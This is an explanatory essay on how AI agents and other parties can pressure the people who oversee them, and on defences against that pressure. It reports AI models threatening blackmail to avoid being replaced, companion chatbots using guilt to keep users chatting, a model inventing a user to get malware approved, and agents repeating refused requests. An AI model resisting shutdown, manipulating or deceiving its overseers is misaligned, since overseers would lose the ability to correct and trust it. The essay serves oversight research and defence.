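These duties haven't started yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. An ordinary coding agent probably falls outside both groups, so Article 14 would not protect most of the overseers in the studies above.

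### An experiment on persistence

To show that an agent's persistence itself lowers scrutiny, a study would have to separate the effect of persistence from that of the number of prompts, and distinguish reviewers who scrutinize requests less from those who just give in.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared ways of giving an AI agent permission to act. People worked with a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond their request. The prompts described each action in neutral wording and didn't recommend approval.

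Researchers could test the effect of persistence by giving participants a coding task, a bonus they would lose if something broke, and a written rule against changing a certain shared file. Early on, the agent would ask to change that file, and nearly everyone would probably refuse. The software would then randomly assign those who refused to one of three groups. In the first, the agent would repeat the request five times over the next half hour, in the same words and with no new reasons. In the second, it would make five different, harmless requests at the same times. The third group would get no further requests during that half hour.

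Every participant would then see a dangerous command unrelated to the shared file, mixed in with harmless ones that look unusual. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting known errors like this to measure whether oversight has weakened. As in Anthropic's study, only the text on the screen would change, so approving the dangerous command would do no damage. The harmless commands would help identify participants who refuse everything, and who would therefore reject the dangerous one without reading it.

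| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People who got the repeated request miss more dangerous commands than people who got different requests | Persistence lowers scrutiny |
| They approve the change to the shared file but catch the dangerous command as often | They gave in to stop the requests, but still read carefully |
| They catch the dangerous command more often | Persistence made them suspicious |
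| Both groups miss more than people who got no further requests, by about the same amount | The number of prompts matters, not the repetition |

With about 100 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, the size of the drop in Anthropic's study. Having the same chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 12% would take nearly 800 people per group. Fixing the wording of the requests would keep the comparison fair, but a real agent could change its approach when its user gets tired. A second experiment could use a real agent and check whether its requests become longer or more confident as the session goes on.

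## Can threats and guilt sway the people who decide an AI system's future?

Some overseers decide whether to retrain an AI system, restrict what it can do, or retire it. Refusing an agent's command delays a programmer only a little, but retiring a model may mean disappointing customers or ignoring a message in which the model asks to keep running. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) surveyed eight researchers, who disagreed widely on how far AI persuasion would sway such decisions.

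The disagreement is understandable because most of the evidence covers either what models do when someone plans to replace them or how people respond to chatbots when little is at stake.

### The blackmail experiments

In spring 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, then its flagship model, as an assistant at a fictional company. E-mails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

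Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the e-mails said that the new system was more capable and shared its values. The rate was higher when the e-mails implied that the new system had different values.

That June, Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives results for five. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. VentureBeat reports a range of 65% to 96% for leading models. All of these models are now well out of date.

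The main objection is that the scenario was contrived. The researchers put a secret about the person the model would need to blackmail in its inbox, and they removed every option except blackmail and accepting replacement. They admitted that the scenario was contrived, and Nolan quotes their statement that real deployments usually offer "much more nuanced alternatives", so a model might find another way to respond.

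Because of this objection, the 96% figure can't be treated as a forecast of what models would do at a real company. The objection is weaker against the narrower finding that models from competing developers would threaten a person without being told to.

Anthropic also says that Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means when it could, such as by e-mailing pleas to decision-makers. Outside such a test, an overseer would probably be more likely to receive a plea than a threat.

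### Would the engineer have given in?

These experiments measured whether a model makes a threat, not whether a person gives in to one. The engineer was fictional, so nobody had to decide how to respond. We therefore can't infer from a blackmail rate of 96% whether every real engineer would refuse or most would comply.

The earlier decision rule suggests that the threat would have two opposite effects. It would make replacing the model much riskier for the engineer, whose marriage might be at stake. It would also make keeping the model look far more dangerous, since an AI system that blackmails staff is an obvious candidate for shutdown. Matplotlib's maintainers could discuss the attack on Scott Shambaugh openly, but an engineer with a secret can't easily show the threat to a colleague, even though it is the best reason to refuse.

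Even if the engineer gave in, the model might still be replaced. In at least one version of the scenario, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer had approved the replacement, so the engineer would have to explain the cancellation to them. A threat against one person should work better if that person can reverse the decision alone and without giving a reason.

### What later training achieved

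In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic reduced this behaviour. They attribute the behaviour largely to a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that a model in an unfamiliar situation fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, treated the e-mails as the start of a dramatic story, and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude.

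Researchers gave Sonnet 4 extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the average rate was 22%. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI passing up similar chances to misbehave lowered it only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values lowered it to about 3%, and roughly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1%.

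Training the model to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well, with about a 28th of the material. This result is more encouraging because the advice looked nothing like the tests. In separate experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

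The models' reasoning also changed. Before the advice training, models that chose blackmail often described it as something like "an ethical gray area" and went ahead because replacement would prevent them from pursuing their assigned goal. After the training, one model considered blackmail, rejected it, and wrote that an AI that would blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown was exactly the kind that people should shut down.

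Claude Opus 4.5, released later, blackmailed nobody in these tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. They cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also scored close to zero after training on scenarios similar to the tests, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

The researchers ran their experiments on models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Later models may have read about it, so they could get a perfect score partly because they recognised the test.

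A model that blackmails less may still try to influence reviewers in other ways. In the British test, Claude Mythos 5, a later model from the same company, invented a satisfied user to get its malware approved.

### When a chatbot objects to goodbye

Companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or romantic partners, provide better evidence on guilt because real people have to respond. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They collected 200 farewells from each app, using GPT-4o to play users who chatted briefly and then said they were leaving.

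In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or implying that the chatbot would suffer. Rates ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none. These companies mostly earn more when people stay longer, but the audit doesn't show whether they designed the replies to keep people there.

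The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The software randomly chose one of six replies, and they could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
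|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| A hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

The two replies most like a guilt trip, in the second and third rows, had the smallest effects on how long people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues also asked people how guilty they felt, and guilt didn't explain why they stayed. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to send more messages without staying longer.

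Most people who kept chatting after a manipulative reply were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of these conversations and found that 75% of the people repeated that they were going. One person told the chatbot, "you're going to stop existing lol". When the chatbot begged people to stay, 54% answered politely and 21% objected.

A desperate plea from a chatbot delayed people by about 26 seconds and made readers much keener to abandon the app. That is weak support for the idea that guilt could stop a company from retiring a model, a decision people can take weeks to make. But the participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues think guilt might work better in a longer relationship, and people who develop or test a model may talk to it for months.

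### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, had long exposure to LaMDA, an unreleased Google chatbot that he began testing for discriminatory language in late 2021. When he asked about its nature, LaMDA described itself as a person and wrote that it was afraid of being switched off. Lemoine came to believe that it was sentient, or able to feel.

He took his case to managers, who rejected it. He also invited a lawyer to represent the chatbot, and in June 2022 he went public with an edited transcript. Google said its reviewers had found no good evidence for his claims. It suspended him for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

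The Lemoine case shows that a chatbot's words can lead a technically trained employee to risk his job for it. Lemoine had no authority over LaMDA's future, and the people who did weren't persuaded, so the case isn't evidence that a chatbot's words can change a company's decision. His questions also encouraged the answers he got. In the published transcript, he asked LaMDA whether it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, which assumed that it was.

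Lemoine seems to have been persuaded more than pressured. He believed that LaMDA could feel, rather than privately doubting it and giving in to make the conversation less awkward. Once convinced, he pressured his managers himself. Unlike the sockpuppets at XZ Utils, who were probably only pretending to be people with a grievance, Lemoine was a real colleague with a sincere one, and managers can't dismiss such a person by checking an account's history.

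### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The clearest case of a company reversing a model's withdrawal involved public pressure from users. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. VentureBeat reports that users organised on X under the hashtag #Keep4o and praised GPT-4o's conversational tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because of overwhelming requests from paying customers.

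People ran this campaign and GPT-4o had no known part in organising it, so it isn't evidence that a model can pressure its developer. But the model's style did help create the attachment. Free Press Journal reports that Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the withdrawal and found that over 33% called the chatbot more than a tool and 22% described it as a companion.

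OpenAI (2026) gives a more businesslike explanation for bringing GPT-4o back. Some subscribers had said they needed more time to move their work to a new model and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI says this feedback also shaped the personality of the later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

These were legitimate requests from customers who had lost something they paid for, but they also put pressure on the company. Users could cancel their subscriptions and complain in public, so the company had a reason to give in even if it still thought the replacement was better.

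The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate demand, because only paying users had got the model back. If OpenAI counted all users, most of them couldn't have chosen it.

The campaign to keep GPT-4o resumed, but this time it failed. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), issued on 10 February, called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last. OpenAI retired the model three days later. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that developers could still use the retired models through its programming interface.

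The two outcomes differed partly because circumstances had changed. The August withdrawal surprised users, but by February OpenAI had newer models with some of the qualities they missed, and most people had switched. The company had also spent months preparing its explanation. This suggests that public pressure can delay a model's retirement and influence what replaces it. However, one case isn't enough to predict how a company would respond if it wanted to withdraw a popular model because the model was dangerous. Users would have the same reasons to object, and the company might not be free to publish all of its evidence.

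### Could a guilt trip be justified?

So far, this discussion has treated a model's plea as something an overseer should resist. That would be wrong if retiring or retraining the model harmed it. People disagree about whether either could harm a model, and about whether developers should encourage anyone to ask.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks threats and guilt shouldn't sway the people who decide an AI system's future. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he argues that AI systems don't feel, suffer or have preferences of their own. His larger concern is that humanity, which will already struggle to control systems more intelligent than itself, may find it impossible if those systems believe they might be conscious and have rights.

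Suleyman directs this criticism at Claude's constitution, which says that Anthropic isn't sure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests matter for their own sake. He says that by using the document in training, Anthropic is teaching Claude to expect protections and freedoms. He made the same criticism in an interview covered by TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

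Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons for changing how the company retires models. Three are the loss to users who value a particular model, the loss to research, and the risk that a model with no other way to object will do something harmful, as in the blackmail tests. The fourth, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is possible harm to the models themselves, so its case for caution doesn't depend on Claude being conscious.

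Anthropic therefore promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, though it doesn't promise to act on those preferences.

Anthropic has acted on some of the preferences its models have expressed. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company kept that model available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. The model had expressed interest in an interview in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", so Anthropic suggested a blog and gave it a newsletter. Anthropic checks the essays before posting them.

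This is the closest thing to a real case of a model's stated wishes affecting its retirement, but it involved no threat or guilt trip. The model wrote that it was at peace with retiring, and the favour was easy for Anthropic to grant.

Researchers can test part of this dispute. Suleyman predicts that training a model on a document like Claude's constitution will make it harder to control. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about the constitution, together with the stories, made blackmail much less common. This result is evidence against his prediction for the models they tested. But Anthropic ran the study and didn't separate the effect of the passages on moral status from that of the rest of the material. Suleyman is also worried about far more capable systems.

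His argument also implies a problem that training can't fix, which is that an overseer who believes a model might suffer will find it harder to retire the model, even if it never resists. Anthropic's policies could increase that reluctance by treating the question of whether models can suffer as open. They could also reduce it, because an overseer can truthfully tell a pleading model that the company will keep its weights and could bring it back.

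A plea can be both manipulative and warranted. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to beg because begging keeps customers, and the chatbot happens to be able to suffer. The begging would still be a sales technique, but ignoring it could be seriously wrong.

An overseer can learn very little from a model's plea about whether the model has feelings. If its answers would include a plea to keep running in 90 interviews out of 100 whether or not it had feelings, the plea shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether it does. An overseer would need other evidence, such as research on how the model works, and could consider that evidence without any plea from the model.

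Calm answers about retirement deserve the same scepticism as pleas. Anthropic says it partly addresses shutdown-avoidant behaviour by training models to relate to replacement more positively, and it accepts that the interviews are an imperfect way to learn a model's preferences. A model that says it is at peace with retirement may therefore be repeating what it learned in training, just as a model that begs may be repeating science fiction.

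## What protects a reviewer from pressure?

The warning signs that two foundations published in 2024 can help a maintainer notice pressure. Other defences make refusing easier, limit the harm one approval can do, or make it harder for someone to keep asking.

### Making it easier to refuse

A written rule lets a maintainer say no without defending a personal judgement each time. The search engine project Meilisearch, for example, refuses AI-generated material from outsiders, even in comments. Its policy is quoted on Open Source Says No, a website that collects projects' policies on AI. The site listed 221 projects in November 2026, according to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects in the AI era* (Chiang, 2026). Of these, 24 banned AI-generated contributions, and most of the others set conditions, such as disclosing AI use.

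It's often unclear whether such a rule applies. Contributors disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of the "slop" pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied, so maintainers may have to guess whether a contributor used AI and then argue about it. Matplotlib's rule gave Scott Shambaugh's colleagues something to defend, but it didn't prevent the attack on him.

A rule about AI also doesn't stop a person from seeking a maintainer's authority. A project could state how long people must contribute before they can publish releases, and that reminders don't shorten the wait. Collin could then have answered Jigar Kumar in one sentence. But a patient attacker would know how long to behave well.

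Sharing the decision also helps, because when a council refuses, as at the OpenJS Foundation, a complainer has no single person to blame. A project could also keep individual votes anonymous, but there is little experience to judge this by, since open-source review mostly happens in public under people's account names. Secret votes would also make it harder for users to spot an unfair refusal. In *curl security moves again* (2026), curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg describes a compromise for security reports. He wants a system where the team can discuss a report privately, with every report published once the team has dealt with it.

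Paying reviewers for their time addresses the backlog that gives people a reason to complain. The ESLint project, which makes a tool that finds errors in JavaScript code, started paying a maintainer to work part-time in 2019. Two months later, it told its donors that it was responding faster to issues and pull requests (ESLint, 2019). This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the project was reporting on its own use of the donors' money.

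Payment is also hard to sustain. ESLint (2026) reports spending about $262,000 in 2025, including $171,000 on maintenance and development, against an income of $204,000. It spent a further $25,000 on a pool for contributors. *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026) reports that it has since ended that programme. Unlike paying reviewers, which gives them time, paying for contributions gives strangers another reason to submit work.

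If pressure turns into harassment, a colleague can read the messages, answer them or ban the sender, so that the target doesn't have to. One of Shambaugh's colleagues helped by explaining the decision publicly. Most of the evidence comes from cases like his, and the tools for handling harassment have gaps. Stenberg complained in February 2026 that GitHub's private security reports had no direct button for blocking the person who sent them.

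In July 2026, curl tried refusing all vulnerability reports. Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the project would handle none until 3 August. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he recalls only one person e-mailing him a report anyway, which he found easy to ignore. The maintainers felt relieved within days and had time for work they had neglected. Stenberg received no complaints that he could remember, though he didn't yet know whether the pause had helped any attackers.

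The relief was temporary, and by October Stenberg described all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded. A general pause is easier to enforce than a personal refusal because it singles nobody out, but a project can't ignore security flaws for most of the year.

### Two approvers

If a change needs two approvals, wearing down one person isn't enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign has a 10% chance of making each of two approvers give in. The chance that both do is

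P(both) = P(first gives in) × P(second gives in, if the first has)

| How the second approver decides | Chance that both give in |
|---|---|
| Independently of the first | 10% × 10% = 1% |
| Gives in half the time once the first has, because the same campaign is wearing both down | 10% × 50% = 5% |
| Always follows the first | 10% × 100% = 10% |

The 1% is therefore a best case. Two maintainers of one project probably read the same angry messages and have the same backlog, and the second may assume the first had good reasons to approve.

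A second approver can also make the first less careful. In the earlier example, approving had an expected loss of one hour, so it was worth spending ten minutes to refuse a single request. If the maintainer trusts a colleague to catch nine bad changes out of ten, the expected loss drops to six minutes, and approving becomes the easier choice. If the colleague relies on the maintainer in the same way, two approvers could be worse than one who knows that nobody else will check.

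A larger team gives an attacker more people to try. If any two of five maintainers can approve a change, and each independently has a 10% chance of giving in, the chance that at least two do is about 8%. That is still much lower than the 41% chance that at least one gives in, which would be enough if a change needed only one approval.

Projects can make two approvers' decisions more independent by asking each to record a verdict before seeing the other's, and by choosing the second approver instead of letting the contributor find one. This doesn't help a project with a single maintainer. At XZ, the second approver would eventually have been Jia Tan, whom Collin trusted. The known takeovers provide little evidence of how well two approvers resist pressure, because the attackers at event-stream and XZ each needed only one person's consent.

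Outsiders shouldn't be able to look like approvers either. GitHub (2021) introduced a setting that lets a project stop people without explicit access from formally approving a change or requesting changes to it. The setting wouldn't have prevented the false review in the British test if the agent had posted it as an ordinary comment.

A two-approver rule also offers little protection if someone can be pressured into waiving it. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) distinguishes a "break glass" bypass, which somebody must invoke and which leaves a prominent record, from an exemption that silently skips the rules. GitHub intends the exemption for trusted automation. The recorded bypass is safer for a person under pressure because colleagues can see it and ask why it was used. But if one administrator can use it alone, an attacker may pressure that administrator instead.

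### Delays, checks and limited rights

A delay between approval and release gives a reviewer time to reconsider after the messages have stopped. GitHub now offers an access token for npm that lets an automated process stage a new version for review without publishing it. Users can also wait before installing new versions.

How much a delay helps depends on how quickly someone finds the problem. The malicious versions of axios were available for about three hours, so waiting a day would have protected users. The first backdoored XZ release was out for 33 days before Andres Freund warned anyone, and he found the backdoor only because his machine was running it. If everyone waits, fewer people can notice a problem. Delays also hold up urgent security fixes, which gives an attacker a believable reason to demand an exception.

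Reproducible builds let anyone compile the public source code into exactly the same file the project published. If the files differ, the maintainer may have added something that reviewers never saw. Collin once made a similar comparison by hand at XZ. The method checks whether a release matches its source code, so it can't catch bad code that a maintainer merged publicly because they were tired of arguing.

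New maintainers don't need every right at once. Under a rule GitHub (2021) introduced, someone with write access must approve automated runs triggered by a first-time contributor's pull request. A project could similarly let a new maintainer merge code for a year before allowing them to publish releases. Collin kept some access to himself, but he let Jia Tan publish releases, which was the most important right.

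If nobody else can publish, an exhausted maintainer who wanted help keeps part of the work they were hoping to hand over. Every extra approval is also another prompt that a busy person may learn to click through.

### Making it harder to keep asking

In 2026, GitHub gave projects several ways to limit pull requests. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) introduced settings to turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators, meaning people with write access. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) added a cap on how many pull requests each user without write access can have open at once. Drafts don't count toward the cap, and maintainers can exempt people they trust.

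Projects can now also reserve issues for collaborators, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026). GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) describes how an organisation can apply one pull request cap to all its projects. Since October, projects have been able to automatically exempt people whose accounts are old enough or who have had enough pull requests merged.

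The evidence that the caps work is mostly praise from users. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes a developer of the AI agent AutoGPT saying the feature has "helped us want to review pull requests again". Maintainers of OpenClaw and of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, are also positive. GitHub chose these quotations to promote its own feature and gives no figures comparing projects before and after the caps. It acknowledges that a cap on one project doesn't stop someone from sending pull requests to hundreds of others.

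These limits offer little direct protection from a pressure campaign. Someone with one open pull request can comment on it every day, and each sockpuppet gets its own allowance. Even when only collaborators can open pull requests, other people can still comment on them. Kumar did not need to submit code to pressure Collin.

Chiang argues that such restrictions address the volume of contributions but not trust, because the malicious XZ releases came from an account that the project already trusted. That's right about XZ, and Jia Tan would easily have met GitHub's conditions for an automatic exemption. But fewer contributions might help indirectly if they leave maintainers less desperate for a stranger's help.

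### What happened after curl stopped paying

curl removed a reason for making requests instead of limiting them. From April 2019, its bug bounty paid people who reported real security flaws. Chiang reports that the programme confirmed 87 flaws and paid more than $100,000. Over 15% of submissions used to describe real flaws, but that share fell sharply as people sent in plausible AI-generated reports in the hope of a reward. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the programme would stop on 31 January.

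This seemed to work at first. A month later, Stenberg wrote that the inflow had "dried out substantially". But curl had moved its reports from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and he wasn't sure whether people just hadn't found the new address. In March, curl went back to HackerOne without the rewards.

The reports then returned in greater numbers, although nobody was paying for them. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg saying they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, averaging more than one a day. They were also much better, and Stenberg says the made-up ones had practically disappeared by spring. He doesn't credit the end of the bounty. When a reader asked what curl had done, he replied as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

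So ending the bounty may have discouraged some bad reports for a few weeks, but it didn't protect the maintainers from overload. Good reports can be harder to deal with than bad ones, because a maintainer can't dismiss them. In October, curl began asking people to report less serious flaws in public, so outsiders could help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws.

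### Vouching and identity checks

Under a vouching scheme, newcomers need an endorsement before they can submit code. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires first-time contributors to get one from a maintainer, as Robles and German (2026) describe in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*. After that, they can send pull requests without asking again. This should stop an attacker from creating ten accounts in an afternoon and submitting code from all of them. However, an attacker can also pressure a maintainer to vouch for them, and vouching for a pleasant stranger feels less risky than merging their code.

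An identity check would tie each account to a real person, making it harder to run sockpuppets or return after a ban. But criminals can buy identity documents, and honest contributors may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Identity checks also have no record of stopping a takeover, and they reveal little about a person's intentions. Dominic Tarr handed event-stream to a stranger without checking their identity, but he might have done the same after a check.

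### Which defences maintainers would use

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers in 2026 about how they cope with AI-generated contributions, and listed 11 defences. They then asked 229 survey respondents how likely they were to adopt each one. The table shows seven of the defences. The study was about the volume of contributions, so the last column, on pressure, is an inference.

| Defence | Likely to adopt it | Effort | How it might help against pressure |
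|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests | 73% | Low | A failed test gives the maintainer a reason to refuse |
| Closing changes with obvious warning signs unread | 71% | Low | Refusing takes almost no time |
| Checking that contributors understand their code | 67% | Medium | The person asking has to do more work |
| Asking about the plan before reviewing the code | 62% | Medium | The maintainer can refuse earlier |
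| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% | High | A person sees fewer requests |
| Requiring verified identity or an endorsement | 39% | High | False supporters become harder to create |
| Rotating the sorting of requests or sharing it with the community | 34% | High | No single person has to keep refusing |

One interviewee said that once people have to explain what they want to change and why, "we can just straight up say, hey, no". Refusing early helps against pressure because the contributor hasn't yet put in weeks of work and come to feel entitled to a merge.

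The survey measured what people would be willing to do, not whether it works. The least popular defence in the table would most directly relieve a person working alone, but it needs extra people with time to spare, which an overstretched project doesn't have. AI reviewers might fill part of that gap, but the way someone frames a request can mislead them too, as Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) found in *SEVRA-BENCH*.

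Afroz and colleagues warn of a "rigidity trap", in which projects protect themselves by shutting out newcomers who might have become maintainers. The damage would take years to appear, because a project can look healthy long after it has stopped attracting replacement maintainers.

### Closing the door to outside code

Some projects go further and refuse unsolicited code from outsiders, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Robles and German examined the AI policies of 209 projects and describe five that restrict outside code while their maintainers use coding agents. OpenAI's coding agent Codex accepts code by invitation only, the web browser Ladybird takes no public pull requests, and Symfony Language Tools has turned them off. All of them still welcome bug reports or other help.

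They reason that an AI agent can now write a change for a maintainer in less time than it takes to review a stranger's version. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that the drawing tool tldraw also doesn't accept outsiders' code. If a project never accepts such code, nobody can wear its maintainers down into merging a particular pull request.

This protection makes it harder for newcomers to join. People have traditionally become maintainers by sending in small changes, learning from the reviews and gradually taking on more responsibility. In a closed project, an existing member has to invite them first. Robles and German expect that members will tend to choose people like themselves, and that a project may have nobody ready to take over when its maintainers leave. Users also lose the chance to get a neglected feature accepted by writing it themselves. These predictions are plausible,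 but the projects closed too recently for anyone to have measured the effects.

Closing may also be an overreaction for some projects. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a terminal library called SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he says that the fixes used to be mostly wrong but are now roughly right. He complains about a few people who paste his objections into a chatbot and post its answers, and he writes that even an occasional exchange like that can enrage a maintainer. But a project could ban those people and keep the useful patches.

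A closed project still has to replace its maintainers eventually. An attacker would find it much harder to earn trust through public patches, as Jia Tan did, but could still send a friendly e-mail like the one that worked on Tarr. A maintainer who had turned away every other volunteer might be especially glad to receive it.

### Which defences suit overseers of AI systems?

Overseers could use several of these measures, but some would make little difference. An overseer usually knows which agent is asking, for example, and so has little need for vouching or identity checks. Written rules are more useful. If a company decides in advance what would justify retiring a model, the people responsible don't have to work out their reasons while reading the model's plea to keep running.

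For the most serious decisions, the best protection is probably to require approval from two people, neither of whom can waive the requirement alone. This would make a threat like the one in Anthropic's blackmail scenario much less useful. The same rule could cover turning off an agent's permission checks, which a tired programmer can often do alone. Requiring two approvals for every command would be far too slow, so an employer would have to reserve the rule for decisions that are hard to reverse or that remove other safeguards.

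Overseers can also treat insistence as a reason for a second look. When an agent repeats a refused request without offering new information, the software could send the request to a different person along with the earlier refusal. The first overseer would then no longer have to approve the request to stop the prompts. Repeating it would also bring more scrutiny instead of another chance to catch the same person at a careless moment.

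The second person should review the request rather than reject it automatically, because the agent may be repeating a warning about a real danger, or the first overseer may have misunderstood it. An agent that proposes a safer way to do the task is doing what the overseer wanted, so the software would need to distinguish a new proposal from a rewording of the old one. It will sometimes get this wrong, and an agent that learns which wording counts as new could go back to asking the same tired person.
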